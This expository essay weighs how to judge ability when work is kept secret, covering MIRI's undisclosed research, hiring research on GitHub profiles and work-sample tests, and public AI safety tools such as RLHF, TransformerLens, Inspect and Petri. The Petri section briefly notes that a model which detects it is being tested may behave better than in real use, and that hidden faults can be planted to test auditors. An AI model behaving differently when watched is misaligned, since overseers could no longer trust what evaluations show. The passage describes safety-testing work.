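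Secrecy also deprived MIRI of a useful way to check its progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led its mathematical research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five categories, then graded the published work. That work matched his predictions in two categories and fell short in three. But more of the research had stayed private than he expected, so the grades were a poor measure of overall progress. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

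MIRI has since largely moved away from technical research. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and communications, because it had little hope that technical work would succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. By the end of 2025 it had a communications team and a governance team, and MIRI (2025) reported only "a small amount" of in-house technical research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its work in 2026 includes a news channel called AI StopWatch and a memo on China's statements about AI governance. The hidden code now matters mainly for judging whether MIRI could run another engineering project.

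### Ways to check secret work

In 2019 a reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors pointed out that a group may be silent because it has produced nothing worth publishing, or because it enjoys believing that it has exciting secrets. Talented teams have spent years in isolation on pointless work. All these groups look the same from outside, so nobody can check a claim of competence that rests on secret work.

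A MIRI-funded researcher replied that donors can still judge an organisation by what it does publish. They can, but the published work may be very different from the rest. In 2020 MIRI described its public work as "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

One compromise is to publish basic facts about a secret project without revealing its content. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a commenter asked how many hours MIRI had spent on its undisclosed projects, what kind of projects they were, whether they were still running, and what past projects showed about the team's competence. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI didn't publish full lists because it wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because of danger. The employee still thought one big research push, apparently the one that Soares had written off, was "absolutely the right bet", but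 said that it had produced essentially nothing. The facts the commenter wanted would prove only that people had worked on something, but a donor could learn from them how much money and time a failure had used up.

Private review would provide much stronger evidence. Outside experts could promise confidentiality, read the code and report whether it was any good. The strength of that evidence depends on how readily they would refuse approval. Suppose independent reviewers would approve 60% of good projects and 6% of poor ones. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 10, as strong as the public project in the earlier example. If the reviewers are friends of the team who would approve 90% of good projects and 60% of poor ones, the ratio is only 1.5. The experts should also choose which parts to read and interview the team to find out who did what. Every extra reader could leak the idea,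 so a group with a truly dangerous secret will want very few reviewers.

Before 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had people evaluate MIRI's mathematics. One forum user recalled that the funder thought poorly of the early work but later made a substantial donation because of the paper on logical induction. If so, its approval was some evidence of the paper's quality, because it had earlier been willing to disapprove.

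A group can also publish the harmless parts of a secret project, such as its testing tools or general-purpose libraries. MIRI was building software for running experiments quickly, and some of it presumably revealed nothing about the theory. Releasing that part would have shown how well the team could program, though not that the theory was sound.

A group can use a dated commitment to prove later that it had a result or forecast by a certain date. The group writes the result or forecast in a file and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes only the string. Recovering the file from the string is practically impossible if the file includes some random text, which keeps anyone from guessing its contents. Once the file is safe to publish, the group releases it, and anyone can run it through the same function and check that the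 string matches.

The match proves that the file existed on that date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove who wrote the file or that the contents are good. A group could also publish strings for a hundred contradictory forecasts and open only the one that came true, so it should announce at the start how many it is making and when it will open them all. MIRI could have sealed its forecasts for the secret research this way and opened them when it announced the failure.

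References from colleagues are easier to get. A former manager may know who wrote the hardest part of a system, so a reference can be better evidence of authorship than a repository. But candidates choose their own referees, and people in a small field rarely criticise their friends in public. A reference is worth more if it describes a particular piece of work, because other colleagues can then contradict it. It is also worth more if the person giving it has nothing to gain.

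### When an empty record counts

In the earlier example, finding no project lowered the chance that a candidate was able only slightly, from 20% to about 15%, because most able candidates had none either. Now suppose the candidates have strong reasons to publish and ample time, and that 80% of the able ones have a project. Among 1,000 candidates, 40 of the 200 able ones have no project, as do 776 of the other 800, the same number as before. Only 40 of the 816 candidates without a project are able, so finding none lowers the chance from 20% to about 5%.

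It may take years to reach that 80%. If an able person has a 20% chance of publishing a strong project each year, the chance of having published at least one reaches about 79% after seven years. An empty record therefore counts much more against someone who has been promising software for a decade than against someone who started last spring.

The table applies the same arithmetic to several cases, using invented figures. Each case starts from a 20% chance that a person has the ability and assumes that 3% of people without it would have a strong project anyway.

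| Who has no public project | Able ones who would have a project | Likelihood ratio of finding none | Chance of ability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A theorist | 5% | 0.98 | just under 20% |
| A laboratory engineer | 15% | 0.88 | 18% |
| An organisation that says it will build AI | 80% | 0.21 | 5% |
| The same organisation, with a good reason for secrecy | 40% | 0.62 | 13% |

Missing code is almost irrelevant to whether the theorist is good at theory. Missing papers or proofs would count against that ability, since nearly every good theorist writes something down. If the theorist also claims to be an excellent programmer, the lack of code does little to refute the claim, but there is no reason to believe it either.

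The laboratory engineer's employer owns the code, so one would expect an empty profile. A 20% starting chance of ability is also unfair to someone a leading laboratory has already tested and hired. If the chance starts at 80%, finding no public project lowers it only to about 78%. It would be more useful to ask which parts of the laboratory's models this engineer worked on.

By contrast, an organisation that says it will build AI has strong reason to show that it can build things, because it needs donors and recruits, and it has the staff to do so. The 80% figure is for an organisation that has had several years and enough money, and a modest public project is enough to count. The figure would be much too high if the project had to be a frontier model, which most able groups could never afford.

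A good reason for secrecy makes the missing record less damaging but doesn't remove the problem, because an able organisation could still release harmless components. The 40% in the last row allows for this. Secrecy also can't raise the estimate much. Even if every able organisation kept all its work secret, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing would be 100% divided by 97%, which would leave the chance of ability at about 20%.

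## How well does a public coding record predict ability?

The percentages in these examples are invented, but research on programmers provides some real figures on how employers read public records, whether those records affect careers, and how well other hiring methods predict performance. Nearly all of this research concerns programmers in general, and most of it predates AI-written code. The researchers could usually assume that people had written their own code, so the results probably show public code at its most informative.

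### How employers read a profile

*Visual Resume* (Kuttal, Chen and colleagues, 2021) quotes a tweet by John Resig, who created jQuery, a popular library for programming web pages. Resig wrote that he would take a log of someone's GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) over a résumé "any day".

Other employers seem to agree with him. Marlow and Dabbish (2013) interviewed employers and GitHub users for *Activity traces and signals in software developer recruitment and hiring*. The employers preferred GitHub activity to a résumé and used it to judge character as well as technical ability. Because a busy profile takes effort to keep up, they saw it as a sign of commitment and of how the person chose to spend their free time.

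Yet these employers rarely read the code. They said that the type of contribution and the way a developer dealt with collaborators mattered, but most checked neither and looked only at the total amount of activity. They judged quality by the project's reputation. Kuttal and colleagues explain that to see what one developer did on a large project, an employer has to find the project from the developer's profile, scroll through what may be hundreds of commits looking for the right user name, and open each change separately. An employer who skips this may be more impressed by someone who corrected a typo in a famous project than by someone who spent a year on a difficult but obscure one.

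Kuttal and colleagues built a tool, also called Visual Resume, to make the reading easier. It combines a developer's activity on GitHub and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, into a card that an employer can compare with other candidates' cards. Nine people from industry tried an early version. All nine formed a first impression from the summaries and then opened some of the contributions. This suggests that the employers in the 2013 interviews would have read some of the code if it had been easier to get at. One of the nine complained that activity figures were "meaningless without quality", so the researchers added rough signs of quality, such as whether projects had accepted the person's changes. Participants in the later evaluation could assess candidates more efficiently with the tool. That doesn't show that they chose better candidates, which is harder to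 study because someone would have to find out how good the candidates really were.

Employers who do read the code can still misjudge it. In *GitHub Resumes*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman explains that he knows how to write good code but it takes longer, so when a project is exploratory and mainly for himself, he prioritises getting it done. He publishes the code anyway in case it is useful. He argues that employers who reject people for messy profiles discourage everyone from sharing. These employers also learn less than they think, since the same programmer may take more care at work. Code that other people depend on is a fairer sample of someone's best work.

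GitHub's achievement badges are a poor substitute for reading a developer's code. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* followed 6,022 developers from 51 organisations for six months after GitHub introduced the badges in June 2022. Of the five types of badge analysed, only Starstruck reliably tracked the quality it seemed to stand for, which was popularity. GitHub publishes neither a list of badges nor the rules for earning them, so an employer can't tell what a developer did to get one. Users themselves had to ask one another what the "Pull Shark" badge meant. The researchers suspect that GitHub keeps the rules private so that people won't work just to earn badges. That worry is reasonable, because long streaks of daily contributions became less common after GitHub stopped displaying their length on profiles.

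### When private work became visible

On 19 May 2016 GitHub let users add their private contributions to the activity chart on their profiles. Visitors could see the number of private contributions but not their contents. Organisations owned most private repositories at the time, so the number roughly indicated how much code a person was producing at work. Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi (2025), in *Big Data and Bigger Firms*, linked GitHub profiles to online résumés for about 300,000 people in the United States to see who changed jobs before and after the option appeared.

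They first had to deal with the fact that the number of commits depends on the workplace as well as the person. One company may want its programmers to save every small step, while another prefers a few large changes. Gupta and colleagues therefore ranked people by their private contributions in each month of the five years before the change, and used a statistical model to split the rank into parts:

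rank = person + firm + role + month + experience and time in the job + unexplained remainder

The model can separate the person's effect from the firm's because some people change employers. If their commit counts jump when they join a firm where everybody commits a lot, the model attributes the jump to the firm. It attributes whatever stays the same from job to job to the person. The personal part accounted for about 66% of the variation in rank and the firm's part for about 7%.

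After May 2016, people whose personal part was one standard deviation higher became 5.2% more likely, relative to the average, to move to a firm with more than 1,000 employees and 3.7% less likely to move to a smaller one. These effects are small. About 7% of the sample changed jobs in a typical quarter, and 40% of those who moved went to large firms. That is about 28 people in every 1,000, and a 5.2% increase adds one or two more.

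The people who moved from smaller firms to large ones tended to get more senior or better-paid jobs. Large firms mostly kept their own productive programmers and promoted them. Gupta and colleagues also found the same shift to large firms among productive people with little experience, less schooling or degrees from lower-ranked universities, whose résumés alone gave employers less reason to notice them. Large firms with GitHub users in their human-resources departments attracted more of these productive people than other large firms, as one would expect if recruiters were reading the charts.

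The change in GitHub's policy probably caused these moves. The trends for productive and less productive people had not diverged in the two years before it, and the difference lasted for the three years after. GitHub also removed the streak counter that month, but if that had driven the result, people with many public contributions should have been affected too, and Gupta and colleagues found no such effect. The size of the effect is less certain. They estimated it at 5.7% in their October 2024 draft, and their estimate of the increase in the closure rate of small firms with productive staff went from 38% in that draft to 56% four months later.

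The experiment is good evidence that employers acted on the counts, but weaker evidence that they were right to. People with higher counts had more career advancements and publications, but long hours or ambition could explain this without unusual skill. Gupta and colleagues could not see what the contributions contained. They argue that contributions meet a minimum standard of quality because a repository's manager has to approve each one. They overestimate this safeguard, because anyone with permission to edit a repository can usually add changes directly, and anyone can set up a private repository and approve their own work.

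Still, the counts in this study are probably less inflated than any that employers have seen since. Hardly anyone had a reason to inflate them until May 2016, when they began to appear on profiles where outsiders could see them. Gupta and colleagues report that productive people's output rose after the change. Some of that may have been extra work, and some may have been the same work divided into more commits.

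Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck found that people contribute more in public when they are looking for a job. The increase was largest early in the search, when people would be preparing applications, and then shrank. Some of it came from first-time contributors. It went mainly into web development, data engineering and projects in the best-paid programming languages, so the job seekers seem to have chosen projects with employers in mind. The dates on a profile are therefore worth checking. A project that someone maintained for three years while not looking for a job is better evidence of skill and persistence than one that appeared a month before the application.

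People who moved to large technology companies showed no such increase. They may already have had impressive records, or they may have expected those companies to rely on their own tests and seen no point in making their profiles look better. The lack of an increase is consistent with the 2016 result, even though private counts seem to have helped people get into large firms, because the private work was part of a job they were already doing and displaying it took no extra work.

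### What stars, commits and accepted changes measure

GitHub users can star a repository to show appreciation or to bookmark it. Stars are the platform's best-known measure of popularity. Merchants sell them in batches of 50 or 100, some users trade them with each other, and some projects have given gifts in return for stars. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs of this trade.

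The researchers looked for two patterns. One was an account that starred a single repository, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and was never active again. The other was a group of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories in the same short periods, as they would if someone selling stars were using them to deliver orders on time. Real users sometimes do these things too, so the researchers counted only repositories with at least 50 suspicious stars, then filtered the results again. This left 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that appeared to have run campaigns to get them, an average of about 320 stars each.

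In a test on a campaign already known to be fraudulent, the method caught 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. It therefore misses some fakes, and the true total may be higher. Suspicious stars do not prove that a project's owner bought them, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal.

Fake stars are a small share of the roughly 326 million stars in the data, and most of them promoted short-lived repositories containing malicious software. But AI was one of the most common subjects among the remaining repositories, so fake stars are a concern for anyone judging AI projects. Some developers also reportedly buy stars to improve their chances of being hired. Hao He and colleagues found that bought stars attract real attention for less than two months and become a liability afterwards, which is another reason to prefer projects with a long history of real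 use.

Even genuine stars measure attention. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found that a project's stars correlated only moderately with how much people used it and did not predict its importance. Stars are even less informative about how difficult a project was to build. A well-chosen list of links can collect thousands of stars from beginners, while an excellent program for a specialised scientific instrument may have only twenty users.

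Commit counts have a different weakness because they reward volume. A programmer can save the same work as ten commits or as one. A programmer may also spend a week finding an error that takes one line to fix, or improve a project by deleting half of it. The 2016 study shows how much the counts depend on local habits. When people moved from firms with low counts to firms with high ones, their own counts rose substantially, and when people moved the other way, their counts fell. They can hardly have gained or lost that much skill by changing employers.

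The share of a person's changes that projects accept looks more informative, because someone has usually read the code. On GitHub, a developer who cannot edit a project directly sends its owners a pull request, a proposed change that they can accept or refuse. But the owners' decisions may depend on who sends the request. *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022) describes a large study by Terrell and colleagues, which found that projects accepted 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's, even though the women's changes were larger on average. The researchers had expected women's requests to do worse.

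Among women who were outsiders to a project, however, those whose profiles identified them as women had an acceptance rate 10.2% lower than those whose profiles were gender-neutral. Reviewer bias is a plausible explanation, since reviewers can't discriminate by gender when they don't know it. But the comparison is not an experiment, and women who keep their gender off their profiles may differ from other women in experience or in the projects they choose. Women's higher overall rate also has more than one possible explanation, such as that women who stay in a field where they are a small minority may be better than average. Either way, two equally skilled programmers can have different acceptance rates, so a gap of a few percentage points between two candidates should count for very little.

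### How direct tests compare

Employers can also assess candidates directly. In a work-sample test, candidates do a task like those in the job, such as finding the error in a program. A job-knowledge test measures what they know about the field. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers by the same rules, while an unstructured interview is closer to a conversation.

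Psychologists measure how well such methods work by their validity, which is the correlation between candidates' scores and their job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. For more than twenty years, the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare those figures with the new estimates they published in 2022. The last column of the table converts the new estimates into the chance of picking the better of two candidates.

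| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance of picking the better candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

Much of the fall comes from a mistake in how earlier researchers corrected their data. Suppose a company tests 100 applicants and hires the 20 with the highest scores. Those 20 scores differ little, so the correlation between score and performance looks weaker than it would have been among all 100. Researchers call this range restriction and adjust the correlation upwards. But in about 80% of the studies, the people tested already worked at the company and hadn't been hired based on the test. Their scores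 varied almost as much as applicants' scores would, so the correlations needed little or no adjustment, but earlier researchers had adjusted them by a large amount.

For structured interviews, this adjustment alone had raised the older estimate from 0.37 to 0.51. The figure for work samples fell for a different reason. Schmidt and Hunter had relied on a 1974 review, which Sackett and colleagues replaced with a newer analysis of 54 studies.

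Some psychologists think the new estimates are too low, because range restriction can matter even in studies of current employees, for instance if the company hired them using a very similar test. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen but doubt that it is common. They made no adjustment when they had no good basis for one, so some of their figures may be underestimates. The ranking of the methods is also less certain than it looks in the table, because results vary a lot between settings. In most settings the validity of structured interviews is between 0.18 and 0.66, so a badly designed interview can easily do worse than a good work sample.

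### What a correlation of 0.3 means

If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance, they account for only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in performance between people.

A correlation is easier to interpret as the chance of picking the better of two candidates. With a correlation of 0.3, someone who always picks the candidate with the higher score will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Roatch, in *The Science-Practice Gap*, makes the same conversion for unstructured interviews and gets 56%. *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, puts the chance that the candidate who did better in the interview is really the better one at 56% to 61%, according to Boise State Public Radio (2021).

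The 60% can be worked out geometrically. For two randomly chosen candidates, let *X* be the difference between their scores and *Y* the difference between their performances, both in standard units. If scores and performance follow bell curves, *Y* behaves like *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *r* is the correlation and *Z* stands for everything the test doesn't measure. On a graph with axes *X* and *Z*, the point for a random pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The higher scorer is the better performer when *X* and *Y* have the same sign, which is true for a fraction ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of the directions. When *r* is 0.3, the arcsine is about 17.5 degrees, so the fraction is ½ + 17.5/180, or roughly 60%.

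This figure is for two candidates taken at random, who will often have similar scores. A test is more reliable when their scores are far apart. With the work-sample correlation of 0.33, a candidate who scores two standard deviations above another has about a 69% chance of being the better one. Tests are also more useful when there are many applicants. If an employer gives a work sample to ten people and hires the top scorer, that person will on average perform about half a standard deviation above the applicants' mean, which is better than roughly 70% of them. An employer who hires every year will gain a lot from this in the long run, though any single choice may easily be wrong.

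Combining methods improves prediction more than perfecting one. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods used together, including structured interviews and tests of integrity and mental ability, reach a validity of 0.61. At that level, an employer choosing between two candidates would pick the better one only 71% of the time.

These numbers are a useful standard for public code, although Sackett and colleagues' table has no entry for it. They found that methods that sample the work itself generally predict performance better than measures of general traits such as personality. A repository is also a sample of work, but its author selected it and had no time limit and any amount of help, all of which a good work-sample test controls. The employers whom Marlow and Dabbish interviewed mostly took a quick look at profiles, which is unlikely to predict performance better than a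 well-designed test.

Unlike an afternoon's test, five years of commits can show whether a person fixes reported errors, answers users' questions and finishes what they start. Psychologists call what people do over months of ordinary work typical performance. They distinguish it from maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try hard for a short time under observation. A short test measures something close to the maximum.

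An employer can get some of both by asking about the public work in a structured interview. The candidate could explain why they designed the program as they did, describe the worst error they found in it, and add a small feature while the interviewer watches. These tasks are usually easier for someone who wrote the code than for someone who copied it. Because each candidate's project is different, the employer has to plan the questions and scoring in advance to keep the comparison fair.

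### Hiring in AI safety

The general research on programmers applies fairly directly to engineering jobs in AI safety. Anthropic has given some engineering applicants a take-home programming task, which has the usual strengths and weaknesses of a work sample.

The evidence is harder to apply to research jobs, because a good engineer can be a poor researcher. Giving candidates a few days to work on a small research problem, then interviewing them about what they tried and why, would sample the work more closely than a programming test. Written reports of failed experiments would also be informative, since they show how a person reasons when the result is disappointing.

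It is also hard to check whether any method of choosing researchers works. Validity studies compare scores with supervisors' ratings, and supervisors often disagree about performance even in ordinary jobs. They may disagree more about research that could take ten years to prove useful. Most AI safety organisations are also small. Suppose one with 20 researchers compared their scores on its hiring test with their later performance and found a correlation of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.66, so the test might be excellent or useless. An organisation would need about 85 people to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Several organisations could reach that number by using the same test and pooling their results, but an organisation working alone has to rely mostly on research from other fields.

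Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and job-knowledge tests are not generally suitable for selecting people who will learn the job afterwards. This is also a difficulty for training programmes such as MATS, which places people new to AI safety with experienced researchers who supervise their work. Earlier research found that mental ability very strongly predicts how well people learn in training, but when Sackett and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet re-examined those figures for the range-restriction mistake. A programme like MATS has good reason to care about how quickly applicants learn, and less reason to expect a long list of finished projects.

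Public work may still be one of the few things beginners can show. *The Open Source Resume* (2026) notes that little is known about how employers view students' open-source contributions. Its researchers interviewed US hiring managers and worked with them to list the traits they want in new recruits and how open-source work could demonstrate those traits. A similar list for AI safety would let applicants spend their time on work that employers intend to read.

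The safest way to use open-source work in hiring is to count it in a candidate's favor without requiring it. Structured interviews take too long to give to hundreds of applicants, so employers need a way to make a shortlist, and a strong project is a good reason to put someone on it. But in the first example of 1,000 candidates, an employer who interviewed only those with a strong public project would miss 140 of the 200 able people. A short work-sample test open to everyone would identify some of them, including engineers whose best code belongs to their employers.

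## What have AI safety researchers built in public?

AI safety researchers have released a lot of software, and some of it is now standard in the AI industry. The most influential example began in 2017 as a method for training simulated robots and programs that play video games.

### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule for awarding it, which is easy for a video game with a score but very hard for a task like scrambling an egg. If the rule is slightly wrong, the program may earn a high reward by doing something nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had a second program learn the rule from people's choices. Most of the team worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, and they were partly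 motivated by concern that AI systems would pursue objectives their makers did not intend.

Their method is a loop of three processes that run at the same time:

- The program acts in a game or simulation, and a standard algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
- A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
- A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

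The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip and adds them up. If the first clip's total exceeds the second's by *d*, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess rating systems turn the gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

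A simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, the programs had improved at most of them, but the Q*bert program never got past the first level. One Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

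Christiano and colleagues followed the same approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, which had dealt with much simpler problems. They made it work with modern neural networks, which may need thousands of hours of practice, while people judged less than 1% of that practice. They also removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, and found that people had to keep judging as the behaviour changed. When the system collected all its comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

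*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) shows how hard it can be to replicate a result, meaning to rebuild it from its published description. Rahtz expected the side project to take three months, but it took eight, and the computing cost $850. Getting the code to work on a supposedly simple test took four times as long as writing the first version. One fault, in how the program rescaled rewards and images, went unexplained for a couple of months because the reward model's accuracy looked fine. Settings that had worked once turned out to work in only one run out of three.

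An expert would have been faster, but Rahtz had the advantage of knowing that the method worked. Rahtz became a much better machine-learning engineer but not much better at research, where the harder part seemed to be finding ideas that are interesting and feasible. A replication is therefore good evidence of engineering skill, while the original work is also good evidence of research skill, because the team had to choose the problem and find out which parts of the solution mattered.

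### How the method reached chatbots

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 and asked people to compare passages of writing. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories in a more cheerful or more descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

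Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Judges preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but didn't prefer them to the output of a simple program that copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the judges were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Their effort to explain the result is better evidence of research skill than the 96% score.

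They also described an embarrassing bug, in which a code change reversed the sign of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text close to normal language. The resulting model wrote fluently but was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Because the instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

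The code they released shows only part of this work, so anyone judging the team by its repository would underestimate it. The code runs with a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, while the main experiments used one with 774 million. It also omits the system for gathering new judgements during training, which was especially difficult to build and debug.

By 2022 the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's customers were using models trained with it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team made InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than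 100 times its size. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's huge success possible. RLHF is now one of several methods that companies use after pretraining to make a model more useful.

How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success is disputed. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic called it "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use, and that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. He had a reason to play the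 method down, since the critic blamed it for speeding up dangerous technology, but neither of them doubted that RLHF worked.

Others found OpenAI's method hard to copy, even with its papers available. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an OpenAI summarisation system from 2020 and listed more than 20 details they considered important. For example, programmers often use the same symbol to mark the end of a text and to fill the empty space after it. Training then ignores both, and the model may never learn to stop writing. Huang and colleagues also found a formula in OpenAI's paper that did not match its published code, and they followed the code. Releasing the code helped, because anyone working from the paper alone would have copied the mistake.

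### TransformerLens

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms a trained model has learned by studying its internal numbers. Neel Nanda had worked on this at Anthropic, which had good private tools for it. After leaving, Nanda was frustrated by the public tools and built TransformerLens, a free library first released in 2022.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. TransformerLens saves these and lets a researcher change or delete them while the model runs. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researcher can run it on a sentence about the Colosseum, copy one layer's activations into the Eiffel Tower run, and see whether the answer changes to "Rome". If it does, those activations probably carry information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

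Version 3 works with more than 9,000 models from over 50 families. The number of families is a better guide to the programming involved, because models in one family share a design and need little extra code. The work demands care, because a tool like this can give wrong numbers without crashing. Older versions rearranged a model's weights by default to make them easier to analyse, so the activations differed from the original model's. Version 3 leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the old behaviour. Getting such things right takes software skill and a detailed knowledge of how models work inside, but not the ability to train one.

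The TransformerLens project page lists eight pieces of research that used the library. Nanda is an author of five, so the other three are better evidence that outsiders found it useful. All eight date from 2023, so the list is a poor guide to how much the library is used today. The list also leaves out people who learned the subject with TransformerLens but never published, such as students of ARENA, a course whose interpretability exercises use the library. Another library, SAELens, has taken over TransformerLens's features for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into parts that are easier to interpret. A count of TransformerLens papers may miss research that uses only SAELens.

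### Inspect and the EleutherAI harness

Other safety software tests models from the outside. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, built *Inspect*, a framework for such tests. The user supplies a set of tasks, and Inspect sends them to a model, gives it tools if needed, and scores the results, sometimes using another model to grade them. A competent programmer could write a simple version in a few days, but it is much harder to make one that many organisations can rely on for long tasks and for models from competing companies.

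UK AISI made Inspect public in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own frontier evaluations. It later published a guide to the methods it had developed around the tool, announced in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, so the repository doesn't contain everything the institute knows about testing models. But Inspect has been well maintained. Its package listing, *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), shows a new release on 20 May 2026, two years after the launch. Regular updates over that long are evidence of how its developers typically perform.

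The number of people behind Inspect depends on whether one counts contributors or maintainers. In 2024 UK AISI reported more than 50 contributors, including frontier laboratories and other countries' safety institutes. Socket, a company that monitors open-source packages, lists two maintainers. These counts can both be right, because a contributor may have corrected only one line while a maintainer is responsible for the package, but they don't show who designed Inspect.

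A companion project, Inspect Evals, collects ready-made tests so that researchers don't have to revive abandoned code from old papers. In *Inspect Evals*, on the fundraising site Manifund, the project's maintainers name the UK institute, its US counterpart and METR among the users. The maintainers had a reason to mention their most impressive users there, but readers can easily check the claim with those organisations.

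EleutherAI, an open research group that has also trained its own language models, makes an older tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. It runs standard benchmarks with public prompts, which matters because a small change in wording can alter a model's score. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval*, hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations have used it, including the chipmaker NVIDIA. The harness also ran the tests for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models. The list of users is out of date, because the page for a later version, EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12*, still includes Mosaic ML, which the software company Databricks bought in 2023.

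The harness's popularity is better evidence that it is useful than that it was hard to build. Researchers want to compare their scores with other people's, so they use whatever everyone else uses. A rival program of equal quality would be just as hard to write but might have hardly any users. Wide use is still some evidence that the harness works, since many people have tested it by using it.

### Petri

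Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to search automatically for bad behaviour that appears only in long conversations or unusual situations, which a benchmark's fixed questions may not cover. A researcher describes a situation, such as a company's AI assistant discovering fraud. An "auditor" model then plays the users and simulates the tools, and a "judge" model scores the target model's behaviour for problems such as deception. A researcher can test an idea this way with only minutes of work. The first tests covered 14 models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

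Petri came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and runs on top of Inspect, so its developers did not have to write the basic testing machinery. Much of the difficulty is making the situations believable, because a model that works out it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced measures against this in January, along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3 added a component called Dish, which can run the target model with the same instructions and surrounding software it has in real use.

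Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models will sabotage AI research. These are few users compared with the harness's, but their choice of Petri is better evidence of quality, because both organisations have expert staff who could have built an alternative.

Of these tools, Petri is the most relevant to judging danger, because its developers had to decide which situations to test and what counts as bad behaviour. Outsiders can read the scenarios and criticise those decisions. They can also train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether Petri finds it. That would test Petri on faults people already know how to create, but it wouldn't show whether the developers had thought of the faults that will matter most in future models.

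### Who deserves the credit?

All of these projects had several authors, and their public records divide the credit differently. The InstructGPT paper lists 20 authors, nine of them as primary. It also credits ten other people by name, and OpenAI's whole supercomputing team, for the infrastructure used to train and run the models. People who are not listed as authors may therefore have done some of the hardest engineering. Someone who mentions InstructGPT on a CV could have had any of these roles.

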